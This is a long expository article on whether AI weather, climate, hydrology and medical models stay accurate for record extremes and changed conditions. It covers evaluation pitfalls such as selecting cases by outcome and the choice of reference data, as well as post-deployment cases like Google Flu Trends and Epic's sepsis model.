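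Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and included two checks. In the first, they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, keeping those in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. A correct conditional-mean forecast does not systematically fall short in such cases. HRES still did better, though on a much smaller set of cases. This version of GraphCast had received extra training on data from 2016 to 2021, which should have helped it because that period includes the test year.

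However, this check leaves out every record that either model failed to forecast. A model that seldom forecasts records can therefore keep difficult cases out of the test. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) warns against testing only on extremes that were forecast, or only on those that were observed.

In the second check, the researchers counted hits, misses and false alarms over the whole year. For each model, they calculated precision (the share of its forecast records that happened) and recall (the share of actual records it forecast). They also shifted all the forecasts up or down by various amounts, so that a model would not score worse merely because it understated extremes. HRES had the better trade-off between precision and recall for heat, cold and wind. This is their best evidence because it includes the false alarms that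 the main comparison leaves out, though it still depends on which data they treated as the truth.

### Scores that count false alarms

A fairer approach is to ask each model for probabilities and to score all the days, not just the extreme ones. For the question "will this be a record?", the Brier score, the squared error of the forecast probability, does this. If a record truly has a probability $q$ and the forecaster gives $p$, the expected score is

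$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

This is lowest when $p = q$, so nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

Suppose the chance of a record is 10% on each of ten similar days, and a record occurs on one of them. An honest forecaster gives 10% every day and an alarmist gives 90%. On the record day alone, the alarmist does better, with a squared error of 0.01 against 0.81. Over all ten days, the honest forecaster does better, with an average squared error of 0.09 against 0.73.

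The Brier score ignores how far the temperature goes past the record. The threshold-weighted CRPS (continuous ranked probability score) includes this by adding up the Brier scores for every temperature above the record $t$:

$$\text{twCRPS}_t = \int_t^\infty \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\, dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the actual temperature $y$ was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise.

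For example, suppose the record is 40 degrees and the day's high is equally likely to be 38 or 43. An honest forecast gives a 50% chance of passing every temperature between 40 and 43. Whichever outcome occurs, the penalty is 0.25 for each of those three degrees, or 0.75 in total. An alarmist forecast that is certain of 43 gets a penalty of 0 if it is right and 3 if it is wrong, which averages 1.5. The score stays proper because the researcher fixes the threshold in advance and days without a record still count. But it treats all temperatures below the record as equal, so researchers also need a standard score for ordinary weather.

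GraphCast and similar models give no probabilities, but researchers can derive them from the forecasts. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons* (2025) proposes doing this by looking at the outcomes observed for each forecast value, with the single rule that a higher forecast must never imply a lower probability of high values. A model that always forecasts three degrees too low is not penalized, because the conversion corrects the bias.

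Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, applied the method to the same three AI models and HRES for 2020, then scored the forecasts with the threshold-weighted CRPS. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, even with thresholds at record level. The ranking barely changed as the thresholds became more extreme.

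So the single-number AI forecasts apparently contained useful information about records, even though they were too mild. But the researchers fitted the conversion to the same 2020 data they used for scoring. A forecaster in 2020 would have had to fit it to data from earlier years, which included few extremes.

### Ensembles and the heat records of 2022

Newer AI models produce ensembles, so researchers can score their probabilities directly. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have the same difficulty with records because they learn from the same historical data. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts. The test covered heat over land in 2022.

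Depending on how far ahead the forecast looked, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above the whole physics-based range even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles, GenCast's in particular, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

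The comparison of missed records includes only the days that turned out to be records, a fault that Wessel and colleagues themselves criticise. Even a perfect ensemble would have more misses among records than on ordinary days, and an ensemble can reduce its misses by forecasting extremes too often. Wessel and colleagues also tried a standard statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble, which cut its misses to 9–16%, as good as the AI models. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and they happened only 72% as often as its forecasts implied.

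Wessel and colleagues' proper scores are better evidence. For record heat three days ahead, they found the following.

| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score over the raw physics-based ensemble | Records that happened, relative to the number forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Raw physics-based ensemble | (baseline) | 1.48 |
| Physics-based ensemble after statistical correction | 14% | 0.72 |
| GenCast (operational) | 21% | about 0.95 |
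| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | about 0.97 |

A perfectly calibrated forecast would have a 1 in the last column. The AI models came close to 1, and their lead over the physics-based ensemble was at least as large for record heat as for milder heat.

*Beyond the record* reports a similar test of four AI ensembles, also in 2022, that covered cold and wind as well as heat. To study what happens when the weather goes far past a record, the paper measures the depth of each new record as its margin beyond the old one, divided by the standard deviation of that month's yearly extremes at that place. A heat record broken by two degrees is therefore deeper in the tropics, where the hottest day varies little from year to year, than in a place where it varies a lot.

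For heat two days ahead, the four AI models had threshold-weighted scores 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record. Their lead grew to 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond the record, whereas a cap on AI forecasts would be expected to shrink it. Their advantage on cold mostly persisted further beyond the old record. Three of the models also beat the ensemble on wind at the old record, but two of those three lost their advantage ten days ahead on the winds that exceeded it most. The fourth, a reduced version of GenCast, did worse than the ensemble on wind throughout.

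The result for the deepest heat records is weaker than it looks, because it rests on only 28 observed cases, some of them probably from the same heatwave. Part of the growing lead came from the physics-based ensemble getting worse. It forecast these records about eight times as often as they occurred.

The researchers also separated gains on days with a record from gains on days without one. For WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement on heat at the record boundary came from days without a record. It rarely raised a false alarm, but it was hardly any better on the heat records that did occur. Avoiding false alarms is useful, though readers of a headline about forecasting records may expect a different improvement. For deep cold, by contrast, all four models did better on the records that occurred.

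### Reference data that change the winner

A forecast error is the difference between the forecast and what happened, but nobody has a perfect record of what happened. ERA5 is one estimate. The European Centre's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts each forecast, is another. The operational analysis has a finer grid than ERA5 and comes from a newer version of the centre's model.

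ERA5 and the operational analysis agree well enough for most purposes, but not on records. By the definition Wessel and colleagues used, ERA5 had 622,799 cases of record heat over land in 2022 and the operational analysis had 795,818. Only 317,268 cases were in both.

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the field's usual practice and scored each model against its own kind of data, which meant ERA5 for the AI models and the operational analysis for HRES. *Beyond the record* re-examined the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid to see how much this choice matters. It selected the records with ERA5, left the forecasts unchanged, and switched only the data used to calculate the errors.

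| Records in 2020, forecast two days ahead | Errors measured against | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 |
| Heat (°C) | Operational analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold (°C) | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 |
| Cold (°C) | Operational analysis | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Wind (m/s) | Operational analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 |

GraphCast forecasts record heat and cold better than HRES when both are scored against ERA5, but worse when both are scored against the operational analysis. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison scores each model against its own data, which gives 0.87 for HRES and 1.42 for GraphCast. The ranking also reverses for temperature errors in ordinary weather, so the reversal has little to do with records and instead occurs because each model agrees best with the data it was built around.

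Selecting records with one dataset and scoring forecasts against another can also bias the comparison. A case can count as an ERA5 record partly because ERA5 is too warm there. The operational analysis will usually be a little milder for the same place and time, which makes it an easier target for HRES. Zhang and colleagues noticed this difference in intensity, so they also selected records with the operational analysis and scored HRES and the operational AI models against it. HRES still did better. That comparison is fairer, but it still includes only days that turned out to be records.

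HRES's advantage is more robust for wind, where it had smaller errors than all three AI models on the observed records, whichever dataset the researchers used to select the records or measure the errors. But selecting cases by outcome still affects the comparison. On the cases where both HRES and an AI model had forecast a wind record, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5, and the results against the operational analysis were mixed.

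The results for AI also depend on which data the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the operational analysis, which the developers had used to fine-tune both AI models. When they switched to ERA5, the results became inconsistent, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records in the three-day forecasts. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5 but did worst of all against the operational analysis.

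To settle the matter, Wessel and colleagues tested the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, on which none of the models had trained directly. WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's Brier score for records by 10% in forecasts for midnight GMT three days ahead, and by 19% in forecasts for noon GMT three and a half days ahead. GenCast improved on it by 7% and 16%. These gains are smaller than the 24% and 21% in the main comparison, but they are the most convincing. The readings are not completely independent, because both ERA5 and the operational analysis use them. Half of the station records were still hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one.

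### Records that a model may have seen before

Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature in 2022 as a record if it was above the maximum for 1979–2017. But according to *Beyond the record*, the version of WeatherNext 2 that made the 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021, so some of these records may have been milder than weather in its training data. Paris, one of the cities in their case study of July 2022, had its hottest day ever in July 2019, at 42.6°C. A heatwave there in 2022 could therefore break the 1979–2017 record without being hotter than the training data.

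Zhang and colleagues' study has a milder form of this problem, because the GraphCast version that produced its 2020 forecasts was trained on data up to 2019. Any familiarity gained from that data would have helped GraphCast, so it cannot explain why GraphCast did worse.

*Beyond the record* dealt with the problem by counting records against the years 1979–2021, because none of its four AI models had training data from after 2021. The models still beat the physics-based ensemble on heat, even the reduced GenCast, whose training data ended in 2018. Training on recent heatwaves is therefore unlikely to explain the main result.

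But a local record can resemble weather that a model has seen elsewhere. A temperature that has never occurred in London may be common in Madrid, and a model trained on the whole globe could learn from Madrid's weather. In the withheld-storm experiment, networks forecast strong hurricanes much better if their training data included similar ones from another ocean. The studies of real records cannot distinguish this kind of learning from true extrapolation, so they do not contradict that experiment. They show that, with or without extrapolation, AI ensembles can forecast many local heat records well, which is what most users need.

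Zhang and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the October papers, but some of their earlier statements were more cautious than the headlines. In slides from May 2026, they limited their conclusion to single-number models and said a study of probabilistic ones was under way. Engelke told Tandon that probabilistic models are more likely to capture records because they produce several possible futures. Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University, who was not involved in the study, described the three AI models as an "older generation".

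The October studies also cover only one year, and neither tested extreme rainfall. Wessel and colleagues examined only heat, and the European Centre has since given its ensemble a finer grid.

### 178 tropical cyclones

Tropical cyclones are rarer than heat records and more complicated. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. They chose the years so that no model was tested on storms it had trained on. For each storm, they measured how much probability an ensemble had placed near the storm's actual position. They scored only storms that appeared in enough members of every ensemble, which left 106 of the 125 and 41 of the 53.

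FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast location better than the European Centre's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms, and the operational version of GenCast did so for 78%. In the earlier period, a version of GenCast trained on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble on 68% of storms. FourCastNet 3, a much newer relative of the model in the withheld-storm experiment, beat it on 58%.

The AI models were less successful at predicting strength. In 2025, FGN and GenCast both predicted peak winds that were too weak for much of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational analysis on average. The researchers included only storms that had reached hurricane strength, 178 in all, so even a perfect forecast made before a storm formed would tend to look too weak. But the physics-based ensemble was tested on the same storms, so this selection probably does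 not explain the whole difference. The test also includes no cases in which a model predicted a hurricane that never formed.

Chalumeau and colleagues also examined whether strong winds went with low pressure in the forecast storms. The rank correlation between wind speed and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the operational analysis. The models reproduced the general relationship even though their storms were too weak. The correlation is a looser test than gradient-wind balance, which requires the right wind at each distance from the centre, and the researchers say it does not show that the models have learned the mechanism.

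The weak winds may come partly from the training data, because ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones. FGN and GenCast learned mainly from ERA5 before fine-tuning on the operational analysis, and their storms' strengths still resemble those in ERA5. A model with this fault could look accurate when scored only against ERA5 and still underestimate the wind that people on the coast would experience.

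## Projections for a climate not yet observed

Researchers could score the forecasts of 2020 and 2022 against weather that had already happened, but they cannot score a climate projection for 2090 until 2090. People will make decisions that depend on the projection, such as how high to build a sea wall, long before then, so they have to judge its credibility by indirect tests.

A model's success in weather forecasting is only limited evidence that it can project climate. A weather forecast starts from today's atmosphere and follows it for a few days, while a climate projection estimates how typical weather will change when outside conditions, such as greenhouse gas levels, change. RealClimate's *¡AI Caramba!* (2024) points out that models such as GraphCast don't track greenhouse gases, so they cannot predict the effect of adding more. Giving them that input would not be enough, because the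 historical record covers only a small range of conditions and the climate of 2050 or 2100 lies outside it.

### A simulated future with known answers

The main indirect test uses a physics-based climate model in place of the real climate. Researchers run the model to simulate the past and a warmer future. They train a network on the simulated past, have it project the future, and compare its projection with the simulated one. Such a network is called an emulator because it imitates a slower model, and it can be about 100 times faster.

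The test assumes that the simulated climate responds to warming much as the real one does. A network that fails probably has a fault that would also matter for the real climate, which is more complex and on which researchers have less complete data. Passing shows that the network has matched the simulator, including any errors it contains.

In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind with SHiELD, a physics-based model from a US government laboratory. An earlier emulator, trained on SHiELD's simulations of 1940–2020, reproduced that period accurately. The researchers then made the sea surface 4 degrees warmer everywhere and left carbon dioxide (CO2) at its historical level. This warms the air over both sea and land in SHiELD, but in the emulator the air over the sea warmed only slightly and the land cooled.

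The emulator failed because sea temperature and CO2 rise together in the training data, so the data cannot show how much of the warming on land comes from each. The power company had the same problem with temperature and daylight. The emulator had learned to rely too heavily on CO2. When the researchers gave it the observed sea temperatures but kept CO2 at its 1979 level, the global temperature it simulated rose by only about 0.3 degrees between 1980 and 2020.

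Researchers can use a simulator to create the missing data. Clark and colleagues ran nine five-year simulations in which the sea warmed by one degree a year while CO2 jumped to a new random level every 30 days. They trained a new emulator on a mixture of these runs and more ordinary ones. Its temperatures in the 4-degree test had a typical error of only 0.22 degrees, although it trained on fewer simulated years than the old emulator (90 versus about 132).

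The new training data also included hotter climates, so the improvement might have come only from the wider temperature range. To check this, the researchers trained another version on data in which hot climates occurred only with high CO2. It did better than the original emulator but clearly worse than the one trained on data in which temperature and CO2 changed independently. Both the wider range and the independent changes therefore mattered.

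The training runs included seas up to about 5 degrees warmer than normal, so this success did not require extrapolation in temperature. An emulator trained only on observations can't be given such data, because nobody can run the real Earth with warm seas and low CO2. Good results over decades don't guarantee stability over longer periods. In one of four 1,000-year runs, the new emulator's stratosphere suddenly changed in year 506, and the global temperature then rose by 1.6 degrees in about eight years for no physical reason that the researchers could identify.

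### Emulators trained on the real record

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Each model received the observed sea temperatures and sea ice and had to simulate the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024. The rules did not allow CO2 as an input, because a network can use the steady rise in CO2 as a clock and learn when particular events, such as a major El Niño, happened.

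On the historical climate, most of the AI models had smaller average errors than GFDL-CM4, the physics-based model used for comparison. This was partly to be expected, since only the AI models had trained on ERA5, the dataset the researchers used to measure errors. The AI models also responded realistically to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. But when the researchers raised all sea temperatures by 2 and 4 degrees, the models' responses diverged.

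| Model | Air over the sea | Air over land |
|---|---|---|
| GFDL-CM4 (physics-based) | warms about as much as the sea | warms more than the sea |
| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | close to GFDL-CM4 | close to GFDL-CM4 |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | warms | warms, but without the extra warming |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | warms too little | cools |

No observations exist for such a world, but there are good physical reasons to expect the land to warm. Winds carry warmer, moister air inland from the sea, and that air sends more heat down to the ground. The cooling in the last three models is therefore almost certainly wrong.

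DLESyM's result is harder to interpret. Its developers fill in the missing sea temperatures over land by interpolating between coasts, and the researchers raised those values by 2 or 4 degrees as well. The network may therefore have warmed the land partly because its input there was warmer. But the treatment of land does not explain all the differences between models, since ArchesWeather, cBottle and MD-1.5 all used fixed values over land, yet ArchesWeather warmed there and the other two cooled.

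The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes from these results that a good historical simulation is necessary for credibility but not sufficient. It also warns that a model with smaller errors in short forecasts may not respond more accurately to warming.

### The right trend for the wrong reason

Even in historical simulations, warming varied more among the AI models than among physics-based models. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the same AI models warmed between 1981 and 2014. In ERA5, the land warmed by 0.96 degrees. Physics-based models given the observed sea temperatures ranged from 0.63 to 1.06 degrees, and the AI models from −0.28 to 1.18. Without MD-1.5, which cooled, the AI range was still 0.26 to 1.24.

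The researchers also tested ACE2-ERA5, a related emulator that takes CO2 as an input. It reproduced the warming on land, but not when they held CO2 constant. Physics-based models run without the rise in CO2 and other outside influences still produced about two thirds of the land warming, because most of it comes through the warmer sea. ACE2-ERA5 therefore gets the historical trend right from the wrong cause, and would mislead anyone who used it to separate the direct effect of CO2 from the effect of the warmer sea. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) proposes hiding some variables from the network at random during training, so that it has to predict each one from the others and cannot depend on a single input.

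Most of the AI models without CO2 as an input simulated a cooling stratosphere, as was observed. The main causes of that cooling were CO2 and ozone, and the models had neither. They probably learned to associate the cooling with rising sea temperatures, which worked as long as all these quantities changed together.

The clearest case of memorisation concerns the quasi-biennial oscillation, a regular reversal of the winds high above the equator. The winds generated by cBottle-1.3 had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual winds in its training years, but −0.1 in 2015–2024. The model generates each snapshot separately from the sea temperatures and the date, so it cannot carry an oscillation forward from one snapshot to the next. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it was using the pattern of sea temperatures to look up the winds at the time.

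cBottle's year-to-year variations in land temperature matched ERA5 slightly better in 2015–2024 than in the training years (a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.78), but its land was on average 0.85 degrees too cold in the later period. A score based only on the variations would not have revealed this error, the one that matters most for a projection.

### What ordinary behaviour leaves out

A longer record would not necessarily solve these problems. Falasca (2025), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, tested this on a toy climate with three variables, one slow and two fast. A simulation of 10 million steps provided practically unlimited data. Falasca trained networks to reproduce the system's ordinary behaviour, then examined how they responded to a disturbance.

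The test uses an impulse response. Give variable $j$ a tiny push and record how much the average of variable $k$ has changed after a time $\tau$, per unit of push. Call this $R_{kj}(\tau)$. If outside influences $f_j$ are small, the response to any combination of them is the sum of the responses to many tiny pushes:

$$\delta\langle x_k(t)\rangle = \sum_j \int_0^t R_{kj}(\tau)\, f_j(t-\tau)\, d\tau$$

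A network with the right $R$ will therefore respond correctly to any small, gradual change, including ones that never occurred in its training data.

When the network's data included all three variables, it reproduced both the ordinary behaviour and the responses to a push well. Falasca then made the fast variables much faster and trained networks on the slow one alone. The better of two designs matched the usual distribution of values closely, but took too long to return to normal after a push. It could not represent the memory that hidden variables create, which the Mori–Zwanzig equation includes as a separate term. Averaging the data over ten time steps, which smooths out the fast effects, largely corrected the response.

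Real climate records leave out many variables, so an emulator could reproduce today's climate in detail and still respond wrongly to a change. The toy system does not show how large the error would be in a full-size emulator, but it suggests a test that needs no future data. A result from statistical physics lets researchers estimate $R$ from a system's natural fluctuations, and they can compare that estimate with the emulator's response, at least for small changes.

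### How much of a wildfire's risk comes from warming

Some studies use machine learning to estimate how much climate change has already contributed to a disaster. These estimates are also projections for an unobserved climate, because they depend on what the risk would have been without the warming. Courts use them when deciding who is liable for damage.

Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, tested the approach on California wildfires. Their data covered 17,910 fire days from 2003 to 2020, including 380 on which a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. They trained models to predict the probability of such extreme growth from the weather and the land. Then they replaced each day's temperature and dryness with estimates for a pre-industrial climate and ran the models again. If $p_1$ is the probability in today's climate and $p_0$ the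 probability in the pre-industrial one, then

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad \text{share of risk due to warming} = 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

For example, if warming raises the probability from 2% to 3%, the risk ratio is 1.5 and a third of today's risk is due to warming.

The researchers compared six models that were almost equally good at ranking dangerous days above ordinary ones. On 67% of the extreme days, some of the models implied that warming had raised the risk and others that it had lowered it. Lawyers on either side of a case about one of those days could therefore have cited a model that supported them. On a typical day, the highest risk ratio was 4.66 times the lowest. The models agreed much better on averages over many days. All six average risk ratios showed an increase in risk from warming, and the highest was only 1.18 times the lowest.

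To find out which scores identify the better models, Chou and colleagues created 500 simulated datasets in which they knew the true risks. They compared 25 combinations of model and correction method under two changes of climate, from today to pre-industrial conditions and from today to the end of the century under very high emissions. Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from the actual frequency of events.

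| | Pre-industrial climate | End-of-century climate |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift (0 = indistinguishable from today, 2 = completely distinct) | 0.405 | 1.378 |
| Median calibration error | 0.00126 | 0.00632 |
| Correlation of calibration error with error in the risk ratio | 0.76 | 0.36 |

A calibration error of 0.006 is substantial because only about 2% of the fire days had extreme growth. The drop in the correlation is a separate problem. Models with good calibration usually gave good estimates of the risk ratio for the smaller shift, but calibration and the other scores the researchers tried were poor guides for the larger one. The conditions that make the models worse also make it much harder for developers to choose a good one.

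The researchers also tested a correction called weighted prediction-powered inference, which uses a model's known errors on past days to adjust its average estimate and gives more weight to the days that most resemble the other climate. In the pre-industrial simulations, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true answer 68% of the time, compared with 25% for the uncorrected method. For the end of the century, the figures were 60% and 31%. These are large gains, but the corrected intervals still contained the true answer much less often than the intended 95% of the time.

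On the real data, the corrected method attributed 17.5% of today's risk of extreme growth to warming, with an interval from 9.7% to 27.0%. The calculation changes only temperature and dryness, so it leaves out any effect of warming on rain, wind or vegetation.

### River flow in a warmer climate

River forecasting has a similar gap between accuracy on past records and behaviour under warming. Neural networks that predict river flow from rain, snow and temperature beat conventional process-based models in a range of applications, according to *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall-runoff projections* (2023). Process-based models calculate how water moves through snow, soil and streams. Nobody has flow records for a warmer century, so researchers alter the inputs and check whether the predicted flow changes plausibly.

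In *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships*, Yokoo, Ishida and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict river flow in a snowy basin from daily precipitation and air temperature. It fitted the flow records well. When they ran it with no precipitation, it still predicted low flow in winter and high flow in spring, when the snow would normally melt. The network had probably learned that the river rises when the weather warms up, whether or not there is any snow. Zero precipitation is extremely unrealistic, so the size of the error is a poor guide to the network's accuracy in ordinary use. But the test does show that the network had not learned that the river's water comes from precipitation.

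Wi and Steinschneider (2022), in *Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections*, used a more realistic change in climate. They trained a network on 15 California river basins and compared its projections with those of three process-based models under the same warming scenarios. They also trained two versions of the network using the process-based models' output, which could make the projections more realistic but did not do so reliably. A network trained on more than 500 basins also responded more realistically, perhaps because it could learn the effect of a change in temperature from having both cold and warm basins in its training data.

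In their later study, Wi and Steinschneider compared three networks with three process-based models and looked closely at evaporation. Some formulas use temperature alone to estimate how much water could evaporate, and they overestimate it in a warmer climate. In past records, hot days tend to be sunny, and sunlight supplies much of the energy for evaporation. Greenhouse warming raises the temperature without making the sun stronger. A network trained on past records can make the same error as the formulas and project too little water in rivers. One trained on basins nationwide still projected an unrealistic 25% loss of water under warming, so more varied data did not fix this fault. The researchers concluded that realistic projections need physical constraints on both the network's design and its inputs.

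All these comparisons are limited because the process-based models may also be wrong about the future. These models are most useful as a check on the network when their projections agree with one another and with basic physics, but the network's projections do not.

### Building in the physics

One way to build physics into a network is to force it to obey a conservation law. Clark and colleagues tried this in simulations where CO2 suddenly quadrupled. The lower atmosphere should then warm gradually, because the sea takes years to heat up. An earlier emulator violated energy conservation by jumping to its final, much hotter state within about 90 days. Requiring total energy to balance slowed the jump, but the warming was still too fast. The emulator trained on independent changes in sea temperature and CO2 got the timing right and roughly conserved energy even without this requirement. In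 this case the right training data helped more than the constraint, which prevented the energy violation but did not correct the underlying error.

Another approach is to choose inputs that will stay within their historical range. As the climate warms, for instance, the amount of water vapour in the air will exceed its historical range, while relative humidity will mostly stay within its current range. A network that uses relative humidity therefore extrapolates less.

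In *Mechanism Learning*, Jiang and Sun (2026) had a network estimate which local rule currently governs a system and then forecast from that rule. In a simplified model of fluid flow, they changed the rule partway through the forecast. The error after the change was 0.77, compared with 0.80 for a network that predicted the next state directly. The gain was small, and they did not test the method on climate projections.

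Hybrid models, which combine physical equations with a neural network, have produced the best results so far. In the tests with warmer seas, the high-resolution version of NeuralGCM warmed the land by about as much as GFDL-CM4 did. It also closely matched the observed land warming of recent decades. This is probably because its equations carry heat from the sea to the land in any climate, so the network doesn't have to learn this from the record.

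NeuralGCM shares much of its physics with the models it is compared to, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods. In physics-based models, the upper air of the tropics warms almost twice as fast as it does in ERA5. Baxter and colleagues found that this region also warmed too much in the versions of NeuralGCM trained for the comparison, even though the training data came from ERA5.

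## Accurate models in use: what happened after deployment

Some models have been in use long enough for outsiders to compare the developers' figures with what happened, which nobody can do yet for a climate projection for 2090. These models include some well-known failures and at least one clear success.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate the current level of flu in the United States. Its target was the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes about two weeks late. Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 past data points from the CDC. They reported that the model's estimates for a later, held-out period had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

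In early 2013 the model's estimate was more than double the CDC's. It overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013, and its estimates for the 2011–12 season were more than 50% too high. Correlation cannot reveal this kind of consistent overestimation, because doubling every estimate leaves the correlation unchanged.

A simple forecast based on the CDC's out-of-date figures and the time of year had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. The searches therefore contained useful information about flu, but Google Flu Trends alone was less accurate than a simple forecast from the figures it was supposed to improve on.

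One explanation is that the model relied on shortcuts, patterns that predict the answer in the training data but are not part of the mechanism. The training data covered only a few winters, so any search that became popular every winter would match the flu figures. The engineers noticed this with searches about high school basketball and removed them by hand. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. Google changed the model after that, so seasonal shortcuts are a less obvious explanation for the overestimates from 2011 onwards, although the errors still varied with the time of year.

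People may also have changed what they searched for. Alarming news coverage in the 2012–13 season could have led healthy people to look up flu, but it can't explain the overestimates that began more than a year earlier. The 2009 version had also handled previous flu scares.

Google's changes to its search engine are a more likely cause. It reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. In 2011 it began suggesting additional searches, which could lead someone who had typed "flu" to search for flu treatments. In 2012 it began listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. This evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the 45 search terms in the model. If the explanation is right, the problem resembles the one Lucas described in economics.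 The fitted relation between searches and illness depended on how the search engine worked, and Google kept changing that for reasons unrelated to flu.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, stressed that these problems are not inherent to work with big data.

### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

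*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study led by Andrew Wong at the University of Michigan, found an AUROC of only 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. In just 7% of the patients with sepsis, the model flagged a case that doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

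The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an explanation for the gap from Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers. Epic had identified past cases of sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of each case from the doctors' response, such as an order for antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

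In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy depended on scores from after doctors had acted. The AUROC over 77,582 stays was 0.87 when the researchers used every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 when they also left out scores from after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for a blood culture or antibiotics. In 85% of the sepsis cases, that first sign came before the patient met the criteria.

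Some of the fall may have other causes. The model has fewer measurements early in a stay. The researchers also judged each stay by its highest score. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria within about five hours, while the others had a median stay of 86 hours in which to reach a high score. But the result fits Singh's explanation. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients.

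In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each health system can retrain on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Version 2 did better at every site.

| Test | Version 1 AUROC | Version 2 AUROC |
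|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 | – |
| Kamran and colleagues, before treatment | 0.47 | – |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |

This time the developer's figures proved accurate, but false alarms were still common. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. Those thresholds ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

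Testing a model while doctors are using it is also difficult because its alerts could make some of its predictions come true. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used. The rate of sepsis stayed steady after the switch to version 2, which suggests this effect was small.

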